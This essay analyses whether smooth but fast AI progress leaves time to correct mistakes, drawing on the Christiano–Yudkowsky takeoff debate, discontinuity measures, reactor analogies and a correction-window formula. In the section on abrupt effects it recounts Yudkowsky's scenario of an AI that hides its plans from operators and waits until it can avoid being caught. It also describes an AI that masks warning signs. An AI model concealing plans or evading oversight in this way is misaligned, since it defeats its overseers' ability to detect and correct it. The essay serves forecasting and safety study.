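# Whether smooth but very fast AI progress leaves time to correct mistakes

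## Smoothness and speed as two properties of a growth curve

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Writers on AI risk have disagreed about how it would unfold since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it publicly. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with inventions building on one another over decades, as Scott Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky expected AI to become superhuman in somewhere between a few hours and a few years. Those now called gradualists agree with Hanson at least in expecting continuous progress, in which each system is only somewhat better than the last and weaker systems change the world before the most powerful ones exist. Hard-takeoff proponents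 expect, or give much weight to, a very rapid and possibly abrupt rise to superhuman AI.

That disagreement conflates the smoothness of a growth curve, which is the absence of jumps, with its speed, which is how much it rises in a month or a year. A curve can have either without the other, and people who need time to notice and fix a mistake need to know about both.

### Reading a straight line on a logarithmic chart

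A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Something that starts at 1 and grows tenfold a year reaches 10 after one year, 100 after two and 1,000 after three. On an ordinary chart, the early years look almost flat and most of the rise comes in the last year. A logarithmic axis gives equal height to equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000, as *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (2020) explains for pandemic curves.

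If x(t) = x₀ · gᵗ, where g is the yearly growth factor, then log₁₀ x(t) = log₁₀ x₀ + t · log₁₀ g. This is a straight line whose slope, log₁₀ g, is the growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year.

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, every exponential is a straight line, whatever its rate. An economy growing 3% a year and a technology growing tenfold a year can have the same slope on the page if one chart spans 234 years and the other spans three, because both lines then climb a thousandfold from corner to corner. A straight line shows that the growth rate has held steady, but readers need the numbers on both axes to work out how fast the growth is.

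A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year, which is a slope of about 3.61/T orders of magnitude a year.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Orders of magnitude a year | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% | 0.012 | about 250 years |
| 4 years | 19% | 0.075 | about 40 years |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 0.30 | about 10 years |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 0.52 | 5.8 years |
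| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 1 | 3 years |

The last two rows look close on a logarithmic chart, where one line is only about twice as steep as the other. After three years, the slower quantity has grown about 35-fold and the faster one 1,000-fold.

Readers can misjudge quantities on logarithmic charts. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents a chart of the country's cumulative COVID-19 deaths, with a linear axis for half of them and a logarithmic axis for the other half, and asked in which of two successive weeks deaths had risen more. Their regression implies that about 84% of the linear group answered correctly, against 41% of the logarithmic group. The logarithmic chart probably misled people because, when growth is slowing, a week that adds more deaths can take up less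 height on a logarithmic axis.

A logarithmic axis can help with the different task of extending a line. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) found that a logarithmic axis gave participants a more intuitive grasp of where an epidemic was heading, at least for growth rates of around 31%. Respondents in the study by Romano and colleagues made worse forecasts from the logarithmic chart, but they were looking at real deaths, which do not follow an exact exponential.

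The unit in which growth is stated also affects how well people estimate it. *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) describes an experiment in which subjects estimated how many infections a country would have after 30 days. The correct answer was around 13,000. Those told that cases grew 9% a day gave a median answer of 5,000, and 65% guessed too low. Those told the same growth as a doubling time gave a median answer of 15,000, and 41% guessed too low. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, also found that doubling times reduce the bias. None of these experiments concerned AI, but the arithmetic is the same.

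### Measuring a jump in years of progress

A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress arrive at once. It divides the new progress by the previous yearly rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large.

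On an exponential trend, the same calculation uses multiples instead of units. If a quantity had been growing tenfold a year and then grew a thousandfold in one year, that year would contain three years of progress at the old rate, which is a discontinuity of two years.

The measure compares a curve with its own past, so it contains almost no information about speed. A quantity that grows steadily by a factor of ten every year has no discontinuity. To show even a moderate one, it would have to jump ahead of its trend by ten years of growth, which is a factor of ten billion. A quantity that doubles every 25 years would need to rise only about a third above its trend.

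Several judgement calls sit underneath any such figure:

- The shape of the earlier trend has to come from somewhere. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the steamship *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, and only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, in which growth itself keeps speeding up.
- So does the metric. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were progress in cost-effectiveness.
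- A metric that goes from zero to something has jumped by infinitely many years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets those cases aside, with the example of the first scooter of a particular brand.

A trend can also change its slope without much of a jump. Measured against a single linear trend, no land speed record jumped ahead by more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Yet around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the rate of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. (If the records are split into several trends, there are four jumps, the largest equal to 25 years of progress.) Anyone extrapolating from the decades before would have been badly wrong about the decade after.

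The choice of metric also affects how a smooth trend feels to people living through it. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, though outsiders can measure it only vaguely. Someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200. On the right metric, both years show the same steady growth.

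### Arrival date, duration and smoothness

People who say AI will arrive "fast" may mean that it will come soon, that takeoff will be short once it starts, or that there will be a jump. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, distinguishes these meanings. It uses "timelines" for the time until advanced AI arrives and "speed" for how quickly capabilities then improve, and it treats continuity as a measure of surprise.

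When advanced AI arrives and how quickly it then changes the world are separate questions. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that many people who worry little about AI now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that matches people across intellectual work) within five or ten years, but think it will take very long to change the physical world. Cotra measures the speed of change by how many years of ordinary scientific and engineering progress would fit into each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work. On the fast view, centuries of progress eventually happen in months, weeks or days. Even on the slow view, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the strongest case its authors could find that an early start and a slow, continuous takeoff are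 together the safest route, but doesn't settle whether that is true.

The length of a takeoff depends on which levels of AI capability mark its start and end. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured from roughly human-level AI to AI vastly beyond humanity's combined intellect. He called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days, according to Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020). Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) measures from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, to the point when it could automate 100%, and gives about even odds that this takes less than three years. A three-year takeoff would be moderate on Bostrom's scale, but Alexander had been calling the same kind of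 scenario slow.

The smoothness of a growth curve does not determine how long the growth takes. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes Christiano, who expects AI that is merely very powerful to come before AI that is incredibly powerful, with a likely gap of years, but it notes that the length of the gap is not essential to what "continuous" means. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Alexander illustrates this with the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it.

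All four combinations of smooth or abrupt with slow or fast are possible, and history supplies cases of at least three.

Growth can be both smooth and slow. The rating of the best chess program on the Swedish computer chess list rose from 1984 to 2018 without ever jumping by more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. World output, which doubles about every 25 years, grows even more slowly.

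Growth can be both abrupt and slow, as the record for tall structures shows. The early Egyptian pyramids, around 2600 BC, put that record more than 1,000 years ahead of its trend. The next jump that AI Impacts identifies in the all-time record came with the Washington Monument in 1884.

Growth can be both abrupt and fast. In 1986 and 1987, new materials raised the maximum temperature for superconductivity in three jumps in quick succession, which put it 26, 140 and 10 years ahead of trend. The record then climbed about fourteen times as fast as before. A hard takeoff in Yudkowsky's sense would also be abrupt and fast, but on a far larger scale.

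Steady tenfold growth each year is both smooth and fast. Hanson's forecast comes close to this. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (Martin and Eth, 2021) summarises him as expecting an economy that doubles every few weeks to months, without a jump around human-level AI or an intelligence explosion (an accelerating feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI).

CeSIA also draws all four, but it associates slow takeoff with linear or exponential growth and fast takeoff with growth whose rate increases. This makes a distinction meant to be about speed depend on the shape of the curve. An exponential with a doubling time of 3.6 months would count as slow because its growth rate is constant, and "slow" would be an odd label for it.

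### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who became the best-known gradualist after Hanson, proposed a test for slow takeoff in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Similarly, an 8-year doubling should come before a 2-year doubling. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for past violations of this pattern and found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture.

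Fast takeoff means that statement is false. Barnett also notes the possibility that world output never doubles within a year, and calls it "no takeoff".

The test concerns how abruptly growth accelerates, so a scenario can pass even if the whole acceleration is quick. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case where AI output substitutes perfectly for human output and triples every year. Four years before the two are equal, AI output is 1/81 of human output. If human output stayed flat, total output would grow by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% over the next four years, and then by 100% in the fifth. Total output would not quite double in the first four years, but ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so the scenario counts as a slow takeoff. The forum writer Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, wants people to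 stop using that term.

Christiano expected the 4-year doubling to come first, because slightly worse versions of a powerful technology usually exist earlier and are already useful, but he also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky disagreed. He argued that AI progress would be discontinuous, and that regulation or deception by AI systems could keep even smooth progress from showing up in the output figures until it was too late.

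## The gradualist case that smooth progress gives time to adapt

Christiano's forecast that a 4-year doubling would come first follows from an argument about how people develop and pay for technology. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, started from the observation that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. The steps run roughly like this:

1. Before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly less intelligent one.
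2. That slightly worse AI would already be enormously useful. It would bring economic growth almost as fast, and military power almost as great, as the better one.
3. People will therefore pay to build and use it as soon as they can.
4. So incredibly powerful AI will arrive in a world that merely very powerful AI has already changed.

The third step is about incentives. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano reasoned that six months earlier, somebody could have raised half as much to train an AI that would merely transform the world, and would have made enormous profits in those six months. A rival who spent less money sooner would also have gained a large military advantage, and could have used it to seize what the company was building. For one project to leap ahead from nowhere, everyone else would have to pass up these opportunities.

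In the opposing fast-takeoff scenario, as Christiano described it, economic growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. Weaker AI systems might matter, but hardly at all compared with AGI, and someone gains a decisive advantage over everybody else while the world still looks much like 2018. He thought the two sides disagreed mainly about the period before superintelligent AI, and much less about what follows it.

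This is why he could say that a slower takeoff means larger effects sooner. Take two forecasters who agree on the year in which superintelligence arrives. The one who expects a slow takeoff must expect AI to be doing more in each of the years before. (Yudkowsky replied that the arrival date isn't fixed, and that people who expect slow takeoffs usually expect it later.)

### Thresholds and the system just below them

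The argument depends most on its second step, because a slightly worse AI might be far less useful. Humans and chimpanzees are the standard example, since their brains are similar but only humans build nuclear power stations. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for technological usefulness. A trait can change abruptly when nothing is optimising for it, but AI developers will optimise for usefulness directly, so he expected AI's usefulness to rise more steadily.

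He treated other possible thresholds in the same way. If the ability to learn anything at all is very valuable, designers will give up speed or low cost to get it early, and the first systems that have it will be weak. AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Today's AI takes a long time to deploy and very powerful AI will take little, but systems in between will take an intermediate time. By the time people drop out of a process altogether, their contribution will already be modest, so their departure won't suddenly remove a bottleneck.

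In each case he points to a system just below the threshold. That is a good reply to the claim that no such system will exist, but it doesn't establish how many months the system will exist before its successor arrives.

Christiano did not expect progress to be smooth everywhere. In their 2021 debate, he and Yudkowsky argued at length about AlphaGo, the program with which Google's DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo rating points a year. DeepMind rated AlphaGo's successor about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. At that rate, this was 16 years of progress in roughly five years, which put it 11 years ahead of schedule. Christiano lowered that figure to account for extra hardware and for self-play, which inflates a program's rating. His estimate of the jump ended at about ten years, up from five or six at the start of the conversation.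 On AI Impacts' scale, ten years is just enough to count as a moderate discontinuity.

His explanation was that hardly anyone had been working on Go. Individuals had written the best programs until a large laboratory took up the problem. In translation, image recognition and self-driving cars, where many people were competing, he saw long, incremental work without big jumps. He therefore expected jumps to become rarer as AI grew into a large industry. He estimated that about $10 billion a year was then being spent on AI research and another $100 billion or so on computer hardware research, and he expected spending to reach trillions by the time AI could automate its own development.

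On this account, smooth progress depends on heavy and fairly steady investment. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if people had spent only $100 billion on research in total and then spent $1 trillion in a single year. He also expected a hard takeoff if people refused, or were unable, to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds, because the improvements they had held back would arrive together.

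### When AI overtakes human researchers

In the same debate, Christiano said he expected AI to become gradually more useful in any given field until its output was comparable to that of people. He estimated how long takeoff would last from there by asking how long AI would need to become twice as impactful, and his answer was about a year rather than weeks.

The estimate follows from continuity in usefulness, meaning that the value of what AI can do has no jumps. The rate at which AI could improve AI by itself starts close to zero. If that rate rises without jumps, it must match the rate at which human researchers improve AI before it can exceed it. So when AI overtakes the researchers, it is improving AI about as fast as they are. If they had been doubling AI's usefulness once a year, AI will be doing the same at that point.

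Christiano asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its capability in ten seconds, when it could have overtaken them at one doubling a year. He compared this to human culture, which overtook biological evolution when it became as fast. He expected progress to accelerate afterwards, with doublings taking six months and then three. He also thought people and AI together would probably be faster than AI alone for a while, because they are good at different things.

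A jump could still occur if nobody built a technology until its first version would be very valuable. Christiano thought developers usually start earlier. He gave the example of Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding assistant, which he considered almost useless when it appeared and expected to improve steadily.

A second version of the argument concerns how long an AI would need to carry out an intelligence explosion unaided. Christiano imagined measuring this time for the best AI of each year, and guessed that it would halve annually, in line with progress in hardware and software. Going from a month to a day is a factor of 30, or almost five halvings, so a system that could do it in a day would come nearly five years after one that could do it in a month. The slower system would have finished long before the faster one existed.

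Much of this depends on the rate of progress, as a little algebra shows. Suppose the best AI at time *t*, in years, needs F(t) = F₀ · g⁻ᵗ years to complete the process, where *g* is the factor by which the required time shrinks each year. An attempt that starts at *t* ends at t + F(t). Starting slightly later leads to an earlier finish as long as the delay cuts the required time by more than the delay itself, which stops being true when F = 1/ln g. The first attempt to finish therefore takes 1/ln g years, if nobody upgrades the system while it runs.

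If the required time halves each year, as Christiano has it, the first successful attempt takes about 17 months. If the required time shrinks tenfold a year, the attempt takes about five months, and the gap between the one-month and one-day systems falls to a year and a half. If it shrinks a hundredfold a year, the attempt takes about 11 weeks, although all three curves are equally smooth.

The calculation also supports part of his position. For the first intelligence explosion to take only a week, the required time would have to halve about every five days. For it to take two hours, the halving would have to happen every 83 minutes. So anyone who accepts the smooth curve can reject a takeoff of hours without believing that progress is slow, but the curve alone doesn't show that takeoff would last a year.

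Gradualists do have to accept that the time an AI needs to complete the process drops from infinity to a finite number at some point, because an AI below some level of ability would never complete it, however long it ran. Cotra, who joined the debate, suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how long that first finite time would be. Yudkowsky expected it to be short, while Christiano expected it to be so long that building the system would be a big engineering project with a uselessly slow result. If Christiano is wrong, AI skips the stage at which it matches human researchers, and both versions of the argument fail.

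### Claims about speed in Christiano's case

The one-year doubling time at the crossover point, when AI draws level with people, is based on a measurement, or at least an impression, of how fast AI was already improving. Christiano said this when he described progress at that point as similar to the current rate unless research spending was growing much faster. If AI's usefulness had been growing tenfold a year beforehand, the same reasoning would give a doubling time of 3.6 months.

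Christiano supported his choice of rate with a trend in image classification, where the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard had been halving in a bit over a year. He guessed that the computing power needed for an intelligence explosion would fall more slowly. For Codex, he suggested revenue that would start at under $10 million a year and double every year. At that rate, a product that started at $10 million a year would take about 13 years to reach $100 billion, compared with four years if its revenue grew tenfold each year.

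Christiano's gradual takeoff would still be fast. He told Yudkowsky that he expected AI to rise "to absurd levels quite fast", and that he would count low AI growth as evidence against his own view. In his 2018 essay, he expected the world to have some time to respond, but he thought the whole process would take only a few years and warned that "we could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance". One early reader wrote that talk of slow takeoff usually came with a vague sense that existing institutions would cope, but the essay gives little support for that.

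Astral Codex Ten recounts that even Alexander had not known Christiano gave one-in-three odds to a fast takeoff. The most extreme fast takeoff Christiano found plausible was one in which AI can fully replace human researchers before earlier AI has had any effect on the physical economy. He called this unlikely but coherent. He also thought the danger of AI with the wrong goals was almost unrelated to takeoff speed, and that even without a fast takeoff there was perhaps an even chance he would end up dismayed by how people had handled it. For him, the main practical difference was that a fast takeoff makes preparing in advance more valuable.

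### What the extra time was meant to provide

Still, gradualists saw benefits in a takeoff with intermediate stages. Christiano thought that well before AI could destroy the world, it would become quite obvious that AI was going to transform it. Researchers could test different approaches to safety on weaker systems, and policymakers would have time to understand what was happening. Progress would also be spread over many companies and much of the economy, so no single group could surprise the rest.

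In the debate he gave examples of the signs he had in mind: Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chip production expanding on a huge scale, and investors putting a sizeable fraction of world output into AI. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, but suspected that this would come too late to help settle his argument with Yudkowsky.

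In 2022 Christiano conceded that there may be no "fire alarm", meaning a signal so clear that everyone can treat the danger as real without embarrassment. Smooth progress may be part of the reason. If each system is only somewhat better than the last, there is plenty of evidence, but it never looks very different from one month to the next.

The economic evidence could also arrive late. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes AI that improves gradually but has no major effect on the economy until it is about to become transformative. The takeoff would look fast to someone following economic output, even if it looked slow to someone following the technology. Astral Codex Ten explains that early systems speed up AI research a little and later ones do most of the research, so the last stages shrink much more than the first. There would then be the least time left to adapt when the warnings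 were clearest.

Having many actors also has drawbacks. Another early commenter on the essay pointed out that in a fast takeoff, a safe AI need only be capable enough to stop people from building a dangerous one. In a slow takeoff, it may have to compete with dangerous AI systems that are already running, which makes it harder to adopt safety measures that reduce its capability.

### Which steps need a moderate slope

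If progress is smooth, weaker systems come before stronger ones, and a mediocre version of an ability comes before an excellent one. But the gradualist argument also requires people to do something between one stage and the next, and smoothness alone doesn't ensure that they will.

The table below shows three rates of perfectly smooth growth in AI's usefulness. The third column is based on an assumed six months to find a fault, fix it and check the fix.

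| Growth in usefulness each year | How much earlier a system one-tenth as useful exists | Complete six-month rounds of repair in between | Advantage of a developer six months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6 | 1.4-fold |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 | 3.2-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 4 months | 0 | 32-fold |

In step 3 of Christiano's argument, people profit from the weaker version, but they can do so only if they have time to install it and reorganise their work around it. Christiano argued that intermediate systems will take an intermediate time to deploy. To change the world before their successors arrive, they must also take less time than the gap in the second column. If they take longer, the weaker version exists without having changed much, and step 4 no longer follows.

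How fast AI improves affects both the chance to practice on weaker systems and, less obviously, the hope that many competitors will be evenly matched. A developer six months ahead has a minor advantage if usefulness doubles every year, but a commanding one if it grows a thousandfold every year, even though progress is smooth and the lead is six months in both cases. Smooth progress doesn't by itself shorten that lead, though competition could.

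One of the essay's first readers proposed measuring the time available to solve the hard problems in two ways, in clock time and in doublings of the economy. Measured in doublings, a smooth takeoff always has room between its stages, however fast it is. But the correction window, the time between the first clear warning and the point after which a mistake can't be undone, is measured in calendar time. Converting doublings into months requires a growth rate, and Christiano's was roughly one doubling a year.

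## The rejoinder that a smooth trend can still outrun any response

Much of Christiano's case rests on the claim that a weaker system comes before a stronger one. In his September 2021 comments on Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky accepted that the weaker systems would exist, because every process has some step that is "continuous on some level". But he thought Christiano was tacitly assuming that "before" meant five years before, when it might mean five days.

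His example was the first nuclear reactor, which physicists assembled at the University of Chicago in 1942. An almost-critical pile existed before it, but only one hour earlier. He treated self-improvement in the same way. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI systems, which is a very short time by the standards of evolution. He thought the equivalent gap in AI research, between a mediocre self-improver and a great one, might be a month or perhaps an hour, and that the difference would hardly matter under anything like current arrangements.

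### Abrupt effects and fast effects

These replies conflate two claims. One is that smooth changes in inputs, such as design or computing power, can have abrupt effects. The other is that the effects may also grow smoothly but still come too fast for anyone to act on them.

Yudkowsky spent most of the exchange arguing that change can be abrupt. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of the technology in a human brain but far less than 10% of the impact. Similarly, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. A small gain in ability would also bring a large change in an AI's behaviour, because an AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its operators would wait to avoid being caught, while one that could hide everything would act. He also doubted that investors would focus on the right systems. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted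 for a tiny share of transport spending, and the system that ends the world might similarly be an odd prototype at the edge of a trillion-dollar field.

Christiano replied that if a world-ending system could come out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes do so too. Yudkowsky thought regulation would hold back such products. He pointed out that designing a vaccine could already take just a day, and that bureaucracy caused the rest of the wait. They struggled to find a bet that would settle the disagreement, partly because the clearest evidence for Yudkowsky's view would come as the world was ending.

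Even if Christiano is right that AI progress will be smooth, it could still be too fast for people to respond. Yudkowsky came closest to making this point on its own when he discussed COVID-19. He wrote that the pandemic was a smooth process, with waves that were fairly predictable locally, yet rich countries still weren't scrambling to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. He added that he wasn't commenting on hard or soft takeoff as such.

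Gradualists can't answer the claim about speed by giving more reasons to expect continuity, because the claim is already about continuous progress. They would have to show that growth is slow enough for people to keep up. The alignment researcher Max Harms has argued that the claim doesn't require an intelligence explosion either, since a constant growth rate can be too high. Someone can also accept the claim while rejecting nearly everything in Yudkowsky's forecast, in which the economy grows by about 5% a year until everyone dies within three seconds.

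### One reactor at two speeds

Yudkowsky's reactor analogy can illustrate either claim. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split further atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. Yudkowsky wrote that there is "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a *k* of 0.999 and a *k* of 1.001.

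Yudkowsky meant this as a point about thresholds. If a nuclear pile receives a steady trickle of stray neutrons and its neutron multiplication factor is 0.999, the neutron level settles at about 1,000 times the trickle. At 1.001, the level keeps climbing. He had used the same pile years earlier, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, to ask whether a cycle that repeats the same process has to behave continuously.

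Above the threshold, however, the reactor's power grows smoothly, and the speed depends on something other than *k* alone. If τ is the average time from one generation of neutrons to the next, then power at time *t* is roughly

P(t) = P₀ · e^((k − 1)t/τ).

This is an ordinary exponential, so it is a straight line on a logarithmic chart for every value of τ. Power grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every τ/(k − 1).

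Most of the neutrons are "prompt", meaning they leave the atom at the instant it splits. If all of them were prompt and a generation lasted a ten-thousandth of a second, a typical figure for a water-cooled power reactor, then with *k* at 1.001 power would multiply by *e* every tenth of a second. It would rise about 22,000-fold in one second.

Real reactors are controllable because a small share of the neutrons, well under 1%, are released seconds later by the decaying fragments of split atoms. As long as *k* exceeds 1 by less than that share, prompt neutrons alone can't keep the reaction growing, so its growth is limited by how quickly the delayed neutrons arrive.

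The Chicago pile shows how much difference the delay makes. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that the pile had a factor of 1.0006 and that its radioactivity doubled every two minutes. A quantity that grows by 0.06% per generation takes about 1,155 generations to double, so an average generation lasted about a tenth of a second, a thousand times longer than the figure for prompt neutrons above. With generations that long, a reactor with a factor of 1.001 multiplies its power by e in roughly one to two minutes. If an operator takes ten seconds to react, the power rises by 10 to 20% in that time.

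Enrico Fermi, who directed the experiment, shut the pile down after 28 minutes and 14 doublings, a rise of about 16,000-fold. With prompt neutrons alone and a factor of 1.001, the same rise would take about one second, still without any jump.

The delay gave Fermi time to act, but he also knew beforehand what he would have to do and when. Before his team pulled the control rod out another twelve inches, he announced that the readings would climb without leveling off. He also knew that raising the neutron multiplication factor by a further 0.65% would bring the pile to prompt criticality, the point at which prompt neutrons alone sustain the chain reaction and the delay stops helping. *If Anyone Builds It* credits the safe outcome to that understanding, and holds that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well.

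### The correction window as a distance divided by a slope

The same reasoning gives a formula for the correction window. Let G be the gap, in orders of magnitude, between the level of capability at which people get the first clear warning and the level after which a mistake can't be undone. Let r be the orders of magnitude gained each year. The window, in years, is then

W = G / r.

For a quantity that doubles every T months, r is about 3.61/T.

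| Growth | Window if the gap is 1 order of magnitude | If it is 2 | If it is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| Doubling every 7 months | 1.9 years | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| Tenfold a year | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| A hundredfold a year | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |

Growth is smooth in every row. With a hundredfold gap, people have 3.9 years to respond if capability doubles every seven months and two years if it grows tenfold a year.

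If the slower trend jumps by one order of magnitude just after the warning, the one remaining order takes 1.9 years to cover. That is about as long as people have on the smooth but steeper trend. In general, if the gap is G orders of magnitude and the trend covers r orders per year, a jump of J orders leaves a window of (G − J)/r. A smooth trend leaves the same window if it is steeper by a factor of G/(G − J), so a jump across half the gap shortens the window exactly as much as doubling the slope does.

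AI Impacts measures discontinuities by the years of progress that arrive at once, and it counts a jump as a moderate discontinuity only if it brings at least ten. On the seven-month trend, a jump of one order of magnitude brings just 1.9 years of progress, yet it cuts the window in half. Gradualists can therefore clearly win the debate about whether AI progress will be discontinuous without settling how long the window is.

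People respond too late if the window, W, is shorter than the response lag, L, which is the time they need to notice a problem, decide what to do and make the decision take effect. Equivalently, they are too late if the growth rate, r, is greater than G/L. With a gap, G, of two orders of magnitude and a lag of two years, any growth faster than tenfold a year is too fast. For any given gap and lag, some growth rate is too fast, and in that sense a smooth trend can outrun any response. But a wide enough gap would leave time at any given growth rate, so whether the rejoinder is right about AI depends on the actual values of G, r and L.

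G is the hardest of these to estimate. Nobody knows how capable an AI must be before a mistake becomes permanent, or which measure of capability tracks the danger. The start of the gap is uncertain too, because a warning is clear only if people read it correctly. Yudkowsky imagined an early AI that partly grasps its situation and avoids doing things its operators would object to. He expected the operators to be pleased that it had learned what they dislike. In that case the evidence would exist, but the gap would not have started because the operators had misread it. If people recognise the warning one order of magnitude late, a gap of two orders is halved at any growth rate.

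The formula also treats r as a constant, though people have some control over it. If developers or governments slow AI down once they see a warning, they lengthen whatever remains of the window. The formula leaves out preparation too. Work done before the warning can shorten the lag afterwards, and Fermi's lag was close to zero because he had settled everything in advance.

Even a window long enough for a response is of little use if nobody knows how to respond. Yudkowsky imagined a world in which fairly crude AI doubled economic output over four years and dangerous AI arrived only at the end of that period, and he thought everyone would still die. He saw little value in extra time without a workable method of alignment, so a favourable comparison of W with L would not have reassured him.

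### Doublings that get shorter

Assuming a constant r also favors the gradualists. In Christiano's sketch, once AI has made AI research twice as fast, the next doubling of its speed might take six months and the one after that three. He was talking about the field's overall output, including practical delays. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a human gatekeeper, such as a journal editor, always remained the bottleneck, Christiano said that in that case he would have been wrong.

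If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months.

At twice the old pace, researchers do a year's worth of work in six months, and at four times the old pace they do it in three. They would see a fairly regular series of improvements, one for every year's worth of work, while the calendar time between improvements shrank towards zero.

No real process can fit endless doublings into a year, so the pattern has to break at some point, but it can greatly shorten the correction window before then. Suppose a year's worth of research at the old pace raises capability by one order of magnitude, and the gap is two orders of magnitude. The window is two years at the old pace, one year if research stays at double speed, and nine months on Christiano's sketch, with no jump in capability.

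The total time depends heavily on how quickly the intervals shrink. If the first lasts *a* months and each is *q* times as long as the one before, they sum to *a*/(1 − *q*). With a first interval of six months, the total is 12 months if each interval is half as long as the last, 30 months if each is 80% as long, and five years if each is 90% as long. If the intervals don't shrink at all, research still gets faster and faster, but there is no date by which all the intervals will have passed.

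Some steps in AI research may be hard to compress below a minimum time. Astral Codex Ten, explaining Davidson's model, mentions training runs that last months and chip factories, which can't be built by thought alone. Like delayed neutrons in a reactor, such steps lengthen each generation, so a given improvement per generation produces slower growth. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its model to account for the time developers need to retrain an AI before they benefit from a better algorithm. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that very fast takeoffs became less likely as a result. One of the group's forecasters, Brendan Halstead, also gave a one-in-four chance that some unknown sequence of steps would make it take at least six months to get from fully automated coding to AI better than top experts at virtually everything.

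A minimum of that kind helps less than one might hope. Ten doublings of research speed, about a thousandfold increase, would take five years if each lasted six months, and almost exactly 12 months on Christiano's sketch. If no doubling in that sketch could take less than a month, the total would be 17.5 months. The minimum would therefore restore only five and a half months of the four years lost to acceleration.

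Something like the first step in Christiano's sketch has now happened at one company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that capabilities at the AI developer Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI is probably the main reason for the faster pace today. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Christiano's intervals also add up to a year, though Cotra reaches that figure differently.

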